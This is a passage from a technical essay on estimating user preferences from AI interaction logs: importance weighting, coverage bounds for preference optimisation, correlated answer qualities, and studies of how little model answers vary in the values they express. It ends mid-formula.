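Here $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. In the earlier example of inverse propensity weighting, 800 records had a weight of 0.5 and 200 had a weight of 3. Their effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/2{,}000=500$, so the change of policy reduced the 1,000 records to the equivalent of 500.

Much larger losses occur in practice. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used a stroke registry to evaluate a treatment policy that an algorithm had learned, and the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) tested how well a language model's treatment choices could be evaluated from the records of 500 patients. The effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient carried 63% of the total weight.

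The loss grows as the new policy differs more from the old one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studied systems that draw $N$ answers and return the one with the highest score. On 3,973 mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 at $N=1$ to about 25 at $N=256$.

A better estimator would not reduce the data needed by much. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) proves a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimator, and in a setting typical of many applications, inverse propensity weighting matches that bound up to a constant factor. To do better, an analyst has to assume something about the rewards. Capping the weights reduces variance only by adding bias, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains.

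The effective sample size can also be large when the log is nearly worthless. Suppose the old system gave detailed answers once in 59,050 conversations and a new policy would give them half the time. A log of 10,000 conversations will probably contain no detailed answers. Every record then has a weight of about 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is about 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

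### What a lower temperature costs

A propensity of one in 59,050 can arise from an ordinary setting. A model might give a brief answer with probability 0.9 and a detailed one with probability 0.1. Sharpening these probabilities to temperature $\tau$ means raising each to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. A temperature of 0.2 raises the original odds to the fifth power, or 59,049 to 1, which gives the detailed answer a probability of one in 59,050.

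| Temperature | Odds against the detailed answer | Its probability | Conversations for 100 sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% | 8,200 |
| 0.2 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.0017% | 5.9 million |

A hundred observations of a rare alternative is a modest target. If 80% of users approve of it, the estimated approval rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. An operator who wants that precision for each of ten equally large groups of users needs ten times as many conversations.

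Propensities also differ between contexts, and they may be positive everywhere but come arbitrarily close to zero in some contexts. Four times as much data normally halves the error, but *Stable Probability Weighting* (2023) cites a result by Khan and Tamer that inverse propensity weighting may converge more slowly in this case.

The table treats each answer as a single choice, but real systems apply temperature to each token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures give different results. In a variant of their example, a model writes two-token answers. One answer starts with token A and has probability 0.4, and two others start with token B and have probability 0.3 each. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers makes the A answer the most common, at 47%. Applying the same temperature to each token makes it the least common, at 31%, because the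 first token is chosen between A at 0.4 and B at a combined 0.6. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to rescaling, which happens at every token when temperature is applied per token, but only once, over complete answers, when it is applied to whole answers.

An operator therefore can't tell from the temperature alone how rare an alternative has become. An answer that shares its opening with many others may be more likely than the table suggests, and one with an unusual opening may be less likely. To calculate an answer's propensity, the operator has to multiply the token probabilities that the system actually used.

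That multiplication also makes the weights very uneven. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) warns that small shifts in token probabilities can let a few samples dominate an estimate. If a new model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the answer's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. An analyst who cares only about length can reduce this unevenness by comparing how often the two models give a detailed answer, instead of comparing exact texts.

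### Coverage and the search for better answers

Operators also use feedback to train a better model, without knowing in advance which answers it should give. For this task, theorists measure rarity with a coverage coefficient. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it as the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives an answer and the probability that the reference model gives it:

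$$C=\sup_{x,a}\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}$$

Informally, $C$ is the number of draws from the reference model needed to get a good answer by chance, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 draws, $C$ is at least 1,000.

"Best" here takes account of KL regularisation. The best policy $\pi^*$ maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty for moving away. The solution is

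$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $Z(x)$ is at least 1 and $C$ is at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. For rewards up to 1, this limit is 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. A heavy penalty thus keeps the data requirement low, but only by ruling out policies that differ much from the reference model.

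With a light penalty, ordinary training can miss a much better answer for a very long time. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In its online version, the model repeatedly draws two answers, a person or another model picks the better one, and training updates the model. The proof needs only one prompt and two possible answers. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value throughout the first

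$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

comparisons. The reference model gives the better answer so rarely that it may never appear in a pair, and until it does, no comparison can favour it. The same argument covers offline DPO, which uses only answers drawn from the reference model.

The formula gives about 134,000 comparisons at $\beta=0.01$ but only six at $\beta=0.05$. Developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1 (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*), so this particular guarantee of failure is serious only near the lower end of that range. Foster and colleagues give a more general bound, under which online DPO may need on the order of $C$ or $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ reactions, whichever is smaller.

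This bound applies to learners that rely on chance to produce good answers. Xie and colleagues add a bonus to the training objective that pushes the model away from answers it already gives. If the model's preferences depend on $d$ features, their method needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, whether or not the reference model covers good answers.

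Deliberate exploration only partly solves the problem of rare answers, because the model still has to generate them. Foster and colleagues prove that, in hard cases, any method that learns from a reasonable number of reactions must still draw about as many answers from the model as the lower bound above. In their proof, one good response is hidden among many, so the learner has to either search through an enormous number of possible model settings or keep drawing answers until the good one appears.

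Generating answers is much easier than collecting feedback on them, though. The researchers' method, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of answers from the reference model and requests feedback only on pairs that differ in ways the earlier feedback hardly covers. The number of answers it generates grows with $C$, but the amount of feedback it needs does not, although users still have to see some of the unusual answers.

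The coefficient can also exaggerate the difficulty, because it depends on the single worst-covered answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose the coverage profile, which asks what share of the target policy's answers are at least $N$ times as likely under that policy as under the model:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

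Suppose this ratio is below 10 for 99% of the target policy's answers and a million for the other 1%. Then $C$ is a million, but $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is only 1%. The researchers prove that the reward lost by drawing about $N$ answers and keeping the best one is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, so on the order of 100 answers would be nearly enough here. But this requires a reliable way to recognise the best answer, which does not exist yet if the operator is still trying to learn users' preferences about the rare answers.

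### Sampling again from the updated model

The lower bounds describe how hard it is to collect the first good alternatives. Kim and colleagues prove that once a log contains some, switching to the updated model can be far more efficient than continuing to collect answers from the original, because each update may improve the coverage of the next batch.

Suppose a model gives detailed answers 1% of the time. Among 10,000 pairs of its answers, about 200 contain one detailed and one brief answer. If users mostly prefer the detailed ones and training raises their share to 20%, the next 10,000 pairs will contain about 3,200 such mixed pairs. The additional comparisons make the next update more accurate, which brings the model closer to the target and improves coverage again. In the theorem, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until the batch size limits the precision.

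Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error in the model's parameters and $R$ a limit on how far the target's parameters can lie from the starting model's. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons are

$$n_{\mathrm{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\mathrm{on\text{-}policy}}\approx\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac R\varepsilon\right\}$$

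The number of comparisons an offline learner needs for coverage is multiplied by the number it needs for precision, while an on-policy learner can largely meet the two needs separately. With $C=1{,}100$, $R=7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give 110,000 comparisons offline and 4,900 on-policy. Here $C$ measures coverage by how much the answers' features vary, and it may be much smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities.

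The theorem has demanding assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the feedback must come from exactly those preferences. The model's scores must be linear in a fixed set of features. Training must be able to reach the target policy, and that policy's answers must vary enough to distinguish the features. Each batch must also exceed a threshold that grows with $C$, so on-policy learning still needs more data at the start when alternatives are rare. Both methods need a first batch about as large as the coverage coefficient.

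With smaller batches, training can instead make detailed answers even rarer, even if most users prefer them. In 50 pairs from the same model, about one would compare a detailed answer with a brief one. If 30% of users prefer brief answers, there is a 30% chance that this one comparison favors the brief answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that sparse feedback can lead a model to abandon valuable answers too early, and that the mistake may go uncorrected for many rounds. They propose a larger bonus for kinds of answers that past comparisons have covered poorly.

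The operator also has to let the updated model's more varied answers reach users. If the model gives detailed answers 20% of the time but the operator sharpens its whole-answer probabilities with a temperature of 0.2, the odds against a detailed answer rise from 4 to 1 to 1,024 to 1. The next log then misses most of the improvement in coverage.

In Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a model trained on fresh answers kept improving over five rounds, while one that reused the first round's answers stopped improving early and then got worse. On general chat, three rounds with fresh answers raised a model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference system from 32% to 45%, while three passes over the original answers raised it to 41%. Reward models supplied the preferences in both experiments, so the results show the benefit of fresh answers when feedback is plentiful and consistent,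 which is rare in interaction logs.

### Conversations of many turns

Some preferences concern a way of conducting a whole conversation. A student might learn more from a tutor that asks guiding questions for ten turns before explaining anything. If an assistant asks such a question with probability 0.1 at each turn, whatever has happened before, it will do so ten times in a row with probability

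$$0.1^{10}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Although guiding questions make up a tenth of the assistant's turns, an operator would need about ten billion conversations to see the whole strategy once and about a trillion to see it a hundred times. Even if each turn had a 0.5 probability of being a guiding question, only one conversation in 1,024 would follow the whole strategy.

Less extreme strategies need less data. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate weighted estimate takes roughly $e^{D}$ records when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average under the new policy. That average, $D$, is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. In a conversation with independent turns, the divergences of the turns add up, so each additional turn multiplies the number of records needed.

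For a tutor that always asks a question, $D$ is $10\ln 10$ and the rule gives the same ten billion. For one that asks with probability 0.9 at each turn, it gives about 43 million. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a factor of about 1.6, so an old log can be used to evaluate a small change in how often the tutor asks, even over ten turns. These figures are rough because the weights fluctuate a lot over so few turns.

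Combining turns from different conversations may not avoid the data requirement that comes from multiplying all the propensities, even if the effect of a turn depends only on the student's current understanding. An analyst might join the early turns of some conversations to the later turns of others, so that no single conversation has to follow the whole strategy. But Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that good coverage of every action and every current state may not be enough when the logging policy depends on what happened earlier, as it does in a chat assistant.

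The proof uses a journey of $H$ stages through two lanes that look identical to the analyst. At each stage, the traveller can continue in the same lane or take one of two gates. One gate always leads to lane 0 and the other to lane 1. At the end, the traveller earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The two possible worlds differ only at the first stage, where continuing leads to lane 0 in the first world and lane 1 in the second. The analyst wants to know the value of always continuing, which is therefore 1/4 in the first world and 3/4 in the second.

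The logging policy first picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3. After that, it takes its most recent gate again with probability 2/3, or continues with probability 2/3 if it has not yet used a gate. It picks each of the other two actions with probability 1/6, so no action ever has a propensity below 1/6. After the first stage, each lane always holds at least a third of the logged journeys.

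Taking a gate erases the effect of the first step. From then on, the traveller's lane depends on the latest gate, and the records look the same in both worlds. A journey is informative only if the logging policy continued every time, which has probability

$$p_H=\frac13\left(\frac23\right)^{H-2}$$

The number of logged journeys needed therefore grows in proportion to $(3/2)^H$. To identify the right value with 90% probability, an analyst needs 43 journeys when $H=4$, 1,110 when $H=12$ and 143,982 when $H=24$. Even an analyst with the best possible estimator, full knowledge of both candidate worlds and unlimited computing power would need this many. Jajoo verified the main proofs in Lean, a proof checker.

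A tutoring log could have a similar gap. If the assistant usually gives away the solution at some point, the rest of the conversation no longer shows where further questions would have led. The log may contain many questions at every turn and many students at every level of understanding, but few conversations in which the assistant kept asking questions to the end.

The theorem concerns a worst case, and Jajoo does not present it as typical. Evaluation may be easier if early events soon stop affecting the logging policy, or if the records contain more information about the hidden state. In the two-lane example, revealing the lane at the second stage reduces the number of journeys needed to four for any $H$. If the analyst can instead collect new journeys by following the strategy itself, seven are enough.

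## Preferences about qualities of answers that rarely vary

Operators usually want to know which qualities users prefer, such as longer answers or a warmer tone. They seldom need to know how users would react to one exact text, or to exactly ten guiding questions in a row. Millions of different texts can share the same length and tone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call overlap between combinations of qualities latent positivity, because a log records only an answer's words, and its qualities have to be inferred.

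They first assume that a text affects the user's reward only through a list of qualities. Write $u$ for the qualities of the prompt, such as its topic, and $z$ for those of the answer, such as its tone, length and accuracy. This assumption, latent sufficiency, is

$$r(x,a)=r(u,z)$$

Latent overlap then requires every combination of qualities to have some chance of appearing. For a comparison between two answers with qualities $z$ and $z'$, the condition is

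$$P(U=u,\;Z=z,\;Z'=z')>0\quad\text{for every combination of } u,\ z \text{ and } z'$$

Under these assumptions, along with consistency and no unmeasured confounding, a developer can predict a choice between two texts that no user has seen. The prediction is the average choice in logged comparisons between texts with the same qualities.

The list of qualities has to include everything that affects the reward. If a developer leaves out accuracy, and accurate answers in the log also tend to be long, the reward model will attribute the effect of accuracy to length. The list also has to include qualities of the prompt, because they can change which answers are best. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. Reactions to summaries of every length would not show how long a story should be.

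### Qualities that always go together

Work questions tend to receive formal answers. Suppose an assistant answers every work question formally and every casual question informally, and its log shows these approval rates:

| | Formal answer | Informal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work question | 80% | never given |
| Casual question | never given | 60% |

The operator wants to know whether formality helps. In the simplest model, approval starts at some base rate $b$, a work topic adds $t$, and a formal tone adds $f$. The log then gives two equations for three unknowns:

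$$b=0.6,\qquad b+t+f=0.8$$

so all it determines is that $t+f=0.2$. If users like formality and the topic makes no difference, informal answers to work questions would get 60% approval. If people with work questions are simply easier to please, those answers would get 80%. Users might even dislike formality, with $t=0.3$ and $f=-0.1$. Informal answers to work questions would then get 90%, and the assistant's formal tone would be costing it approval.

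If the effects of topic and tone are additive, filling one empty cell of the table would be enough. If they interact, the operator needs all four cells, which is why latent overlap covers every combination.

Comparisons between two answers to the same question remove part of the problem, because anything the topic adds to both rewards cancels. But if both answers are always formal, the effect of tone cancels as well. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two qualities of the answer, $r=w_1z_1+w_2z_2$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the first answer are

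$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1(z_1-z_1')+w_2(z_2-z_2')$$

If a quality never differs between the two answers in a pair, its term is always zero, and its weight can't be estimated from any number of comparisons. If both qualities always differ by the same amount $d$, the right-hand side becomes $(w_1+w_2)d$, and the data determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 then predict the same choices as weights of 2 and −1, even though the second set means that users dislike the second quality.

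### A reward model trained on correlated qualities

Qualities of real answers usually correlate without matching perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what this does to a reward model, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from several language models with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They chose truthfulness ($z_1$) and instruction-following ($z_2$), and defined an artificial user whose reward was

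$$r=\tfrac14 z_1+\tfrac34 z_2$$

The reward model saw only the texts and which answer this user preferred. It had to work out both the qualities and their weights.

Pairs of answers are informative when each answer is better on one of the two qualities. Suppose answer A scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following, while B scores 3 for each. The artificial user prefers B, with a weighted score of 3 to A's 2.75. A model that weighted the two qualities equally would score A higher, at 3.5 to 3. When one answer is better on both qualities, any positive weights favor it, so we can infer little about the weights from the user's choice.

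The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, varying how strongly the differences in truthfulness and instruction-following correlated. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on shifted data made up only of pairs in which the qualities conflicted. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is

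$$\frac12-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The second column of the table gives this share, and the others give the measured accuracy.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on shifted data fell by 6.7 points as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. The shifted data were harder even with no correlation in training, so only part of the almost 10-point gap in the last row is due to correlation. Accuracy on similar data fell by only 1.7 points, so an operator who tests a reward model on held-out records from the same log would see little sign of the problem. The correlations in the table are realistic, since truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 across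 all of UltraFeedback.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this result as a statistical problem, not a failure of identification. At any correlation below 1, some pairs still conflict, so unlimited data would reveal the weights. By the formula, a log with a correlation of 0.9 needs about 3.5 times as many pairs as an uncorrelated one to contain the same number of conflicts. At a correlation of exactly 1, no pairs conflict, so a larger log would not help.

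### Users whose aims decide their prompts

In their second experiment, some combinations do disappear. The dataset, from Anthropic, has two halves. In one, people asked for assistance, and the labels rank the answers by helpfulness. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the labels rank the answers by harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat these two standards as the aims of two groups of users, so a user's aim determines both the kind of prompt they write and how they judge the replies. The researchers asked whether a reward model could predict which replies one group would choose for the other group's prompts.

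To check the predictions, the researchers used synthetic labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues generated in 2024, which judge each half of the data by the other half's standard. These labels also made it possible to mix the groups. In six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, the share of prompts that matched the user's aim ranged from 50%, where aim and prompt were unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

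They trained three kinds of reward model. The simple model took the user's aim as an extra input. The two-headed model used one shared representation of the text, with a separate scorer for each aim. The adversarial model added a training penalty for representations that could be used to predict the user's aim, which reduced its reliance on the type of prompt. The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, where random guessing would score 50%.

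| Prompts that match the user's aim | Simple | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When aims fully determined prompts, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases but 64% to 68% on matched ones. The researchers expected this, because latent overlap probably fails in that training set. Adding a small number of mismatched cases helped more than improving the model's design, and the better designs helped only when the data contained some of these cases. The adversarial model was the worst of the three with no mismatched cases but the best with 10%, or about 3,000 comparisons. At that point it had already made more than half of the improvement it made at 50%.

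The researchers gave the models each user's aim, which interaction logs rarely record, so the task was easier than an operator's in that respect. But the experiments may overstate the difficulty, because both used small networks on top of fixed representations from an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model might generalise better from the same comparisons.

### What people chose and what 21 models offered

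Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose the correlations in their experiments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much real models' answers vary on qualities that matter to people. The study, led by researchers at Meta, produced a public dataset called Community Alignment.

It began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that were nationally representative on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips, travel advice or help with a wedding toast. Each person saw 20 of them and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three to represent two opposite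 values and a balance between them.

Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. For example, one answer to a person struggling with a loss might draw on faith, while another might tell them that healing takes time. The second dimension runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance.

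The researchers scored each choice as 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores. These averages varied widely on both dimensions within every country, but the countries differed little from one another, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, which answered freely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with the balanced answer that people had seen and judged which way, if either, it leaned. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. Models leaned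 the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

The 41% figure is weaker evidence about satisfaction than it may seem, because it leaves out every time someone chose the default Llama answer. That happened between 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. When the researchers included those choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial share in every country still leaned towards survival values. Individual scores are also noisy. Twenty prompts would include about seven for each dimension, and an American who often chose the default might have only three that counted. Some of the variation among people is therefore probably due to chance, whereas each model's score averages over all the prompts.

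The answers a user can choose between matter more for learning preferences. The researchers drew sets of four answers from each model, since annotators usually see at most four, and checked whether each set contained at least one answer with a given value. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. A user who wanted either kind of answer could not show that preference by choosing from a set that lacked it.

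The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension, so the survey's percentages are approximate. The survey also covers few prompts, and the participants wrote none of them. People may judge advice about their own bereavement differently from a sample answer about someone else's. The two dimensions leave out many other values, but this matters less to the argument. If ordinary answers rarely vary on two of the best-known differences in human values, there is little reason to expect them to cover subtler ones well.

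### Varied wording without varied values

The models produced these sets at a temperature of 1. The researchers also tried lower temperatures and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the answers.

Many of the random choices a model makes between tokens affect only its wording, and the temperature setting doesn't specifically control which values an answer expresses. Suppose a model can answer a message about grief with 1,000 equally likely texts, of which 960 are secular and 40 draw on faith. If temperature were applied to whole answers, equal probabilities would stay equal, so the user would have a 4% chance of an answer that draws on faith at any temperature above zero. Real probabilities are uneven, and models apply temperature to each token, so changing it may make religious answers more or less common.

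Drawing more answers is also inefficient. If four independent draws include a traditional answer 15% of the time, each draw has about a 4% chance of being one:

$$1-(1-0.04)^4\approx0.15$$

At that rate, an operator would need to draw 23 answers for a 60% chance of at least one traditional answer, which is more than any user wants to read. The operator would need even more draws if the rate varies between prompts.

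Zhang and colleagues avoided this by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely in the same set. This method raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers already but seldom did so by default.

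*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompt does not always widen the range of ideas. The researchers asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors, and tried five rewordings of the prompt that called for originality. All five generally made the texts more varied by numerical measures, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 at most, a change small enough to be chance. The models wrote each answer separately. A model that cannot see its other answers may avoid the most obvious idea every time and still choose the same second idea. The two studies measured different things, so they do not prove that writing the answers together caused the difference in results, but the results fit that explanation.

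### Training on sets with and without contrast

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied answers make a preference easier to learn. They built three training sets from prompts in PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. In the first set, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers to each prompt independently. The second kept the original answers from PRISM's 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four deliberately different answers.

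A GPT-4o judge then simulated a user with a fixed taste, such as always choosing the most traditional answer. The researchers tried to teach each of the four tastes to two sizes of Llama model, and had the same judge compare each adapted model's answers with the original's. A win rate of 50% means the training had no effect. The table shows the results for the smaller model trained with direct preference optimisation.

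| Taste to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Across the fine-tuning methods, independent answers gave win rates between 43% and 68%, mostly near chance. With deliberately different answers, 18 of the 24 fine-tuned models reached about 70% or more. Five of the six exceptions were models learning the secular-rational taste, which the original model already largely had. Showing a model ten examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, worked well only for self-expression.

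Answers from 21 models were little better than answers from one, because most of those models had similar tendencies. Contrasting answers also helped with the two preferences that ordinary answers already satisfy. If all four answers are secular, the difference in that quality is zero in the Bradley–Terry equation, and a user who likes secular answers can only choose between them on other grounds, so the choice does not reveal that preference.

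Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the adapted models may have learned some of its quirks. On 120 comparisons, the judge matched the researchers' hand labels 86% of the time for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Zhang and colleagues argue that the comparison between training sets is still fair because they all used the same judge. This argument is more convincing for direct preference optimisation than for the reinforcement learning method they also tried. With reinforcement learning, models trained on independent answers tended to collapse into refusals, and the researchers often had to use a heavier KL penalty to prevent this. That penalty kept those models closer to the original, which may partly explain their weaker results.

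The experiments therefore show that a consistent taste can be learned once the answers differ in the relevant quality. Real users are less consistent than a judge with one instruction. For the public dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. In the first turn of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately different answers and one default answer.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Community Alignment dataset to adapt a Llama model to particular countries, and scored the results against surveys of national culture. Training on the dataset brought moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. They argue that the dataset mostly records preferences about generic assistant answers, and that these preferences mix values with everything else people like. The earlier finding that countries differed little on everyday prompts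 would also help explain the result.

Their own dataset, which turns answers from a 92-country values survey into synthetic comparisons, did better, reducing the error by 16% to 28% in the five countries they tested. But the adapted models still resembled one another far more than the countries did, and kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, instead of using direct preference optimisation, raised this to 30%. Varied training data can therefore produce a model whose answers vary much less, and the next log will contain only that model's answers.

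### How varied current models are

Some of the 21 models in the Community Alignment survey, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Studies from the second half of 2026 cover newer models, but they measure how similar texts are rather than which values the texts express.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models released by 12 providers between March 2023 and July 2026. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between answers from different providers. For the task of inventing unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study took one answer per model and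 prompt, so it cannot show how much a single model's answers to the same prompt vary.

Embedding scores can make answers look more alike than they are. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind*, treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that answers had converged. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed this threshold, because both answers responded to the same prompt. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. That paper had no human answers for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have varied more. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people and finds that answers from different model families resemble each other more than human answers do in almost every language it tests. All the exceptions involve two very small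 models whose answers became incoherent outside English, which made them look diverse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. When they asked their 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The other comparisons were to 36 different things, many of which appeared very rarely. Overlap may therefore hold for a candle or a glacier, but it would take many logged requests to learn whether users like either one. Some answers listed several metaphors, and a user's approval of such a list does not show which metaphor they liked.

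An operator's log usually comes from one model or a few, so repetition within a model matters more than similarity between different companies' models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It compared 18 models on 25 features of their answers, including meaning, vocabulary, length and formatting, using at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. It also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. As newer models came out, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly.

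Two answers from the same model to the same prompt differed in length by 486 characters on average, compared with 1,511 for answers from different models. Only one of the two answers used headings in 8% of same-model pairs, compared with 40% of pairs from different models. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, so a lower, more cautious setting would probably leave less variation. An operator who checked for variety with embeddings alone could miss this pattern, because embedding similarity had almost no relationship with headings or length. The people in the study did notice both when they judged how similarly two answers were written. According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), requiring a structured format makes answers vary even less.

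Qiu and colleagues caution that they sampled only open and lightweight models answering in English, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. They also traced two open training pipelines stage by stage. During preference optimisation, the stage that trains a model on comparisons between answers, the two pipelines' answers became more similar in meaning but less similar in their use of headings and their opening and closing phrases.

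As models grow more different, an operator could gain overlap by pooling logs from several of them, but it would still be hard to separate the effects of habits that occur together in each model's answers. If one model writes long answers with headings and a friendly closing line, and another writes short, plain ones, the pooled log shows which style users prefer but not whether length, headings or friendliness made the difference. To separate the effects of length and headings, at least one model would have to write long answers without headings, or short ones with them.

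## How a system that always picks its best guess can stop learning

Most of the logs discussed so far came from fixed policies. Many systems instead keep learning from users' reactions to their answers, so their current estimates determine which answers are logged next. If such a system always gives the answer it ranks highest, a few unlucky reactions early on can make it drop the best answer for good, and its log will never contain the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

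### Two styles tried once each

Researchers study this situation as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A learner chooses again and again among several options. Each option pays a random reward with an unknown average, and the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. It can exploit what it knows by choosing the option that looks best, or explore by choosing another option to learn more about it. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time. If $\mu^*$ is the best option's average reward and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

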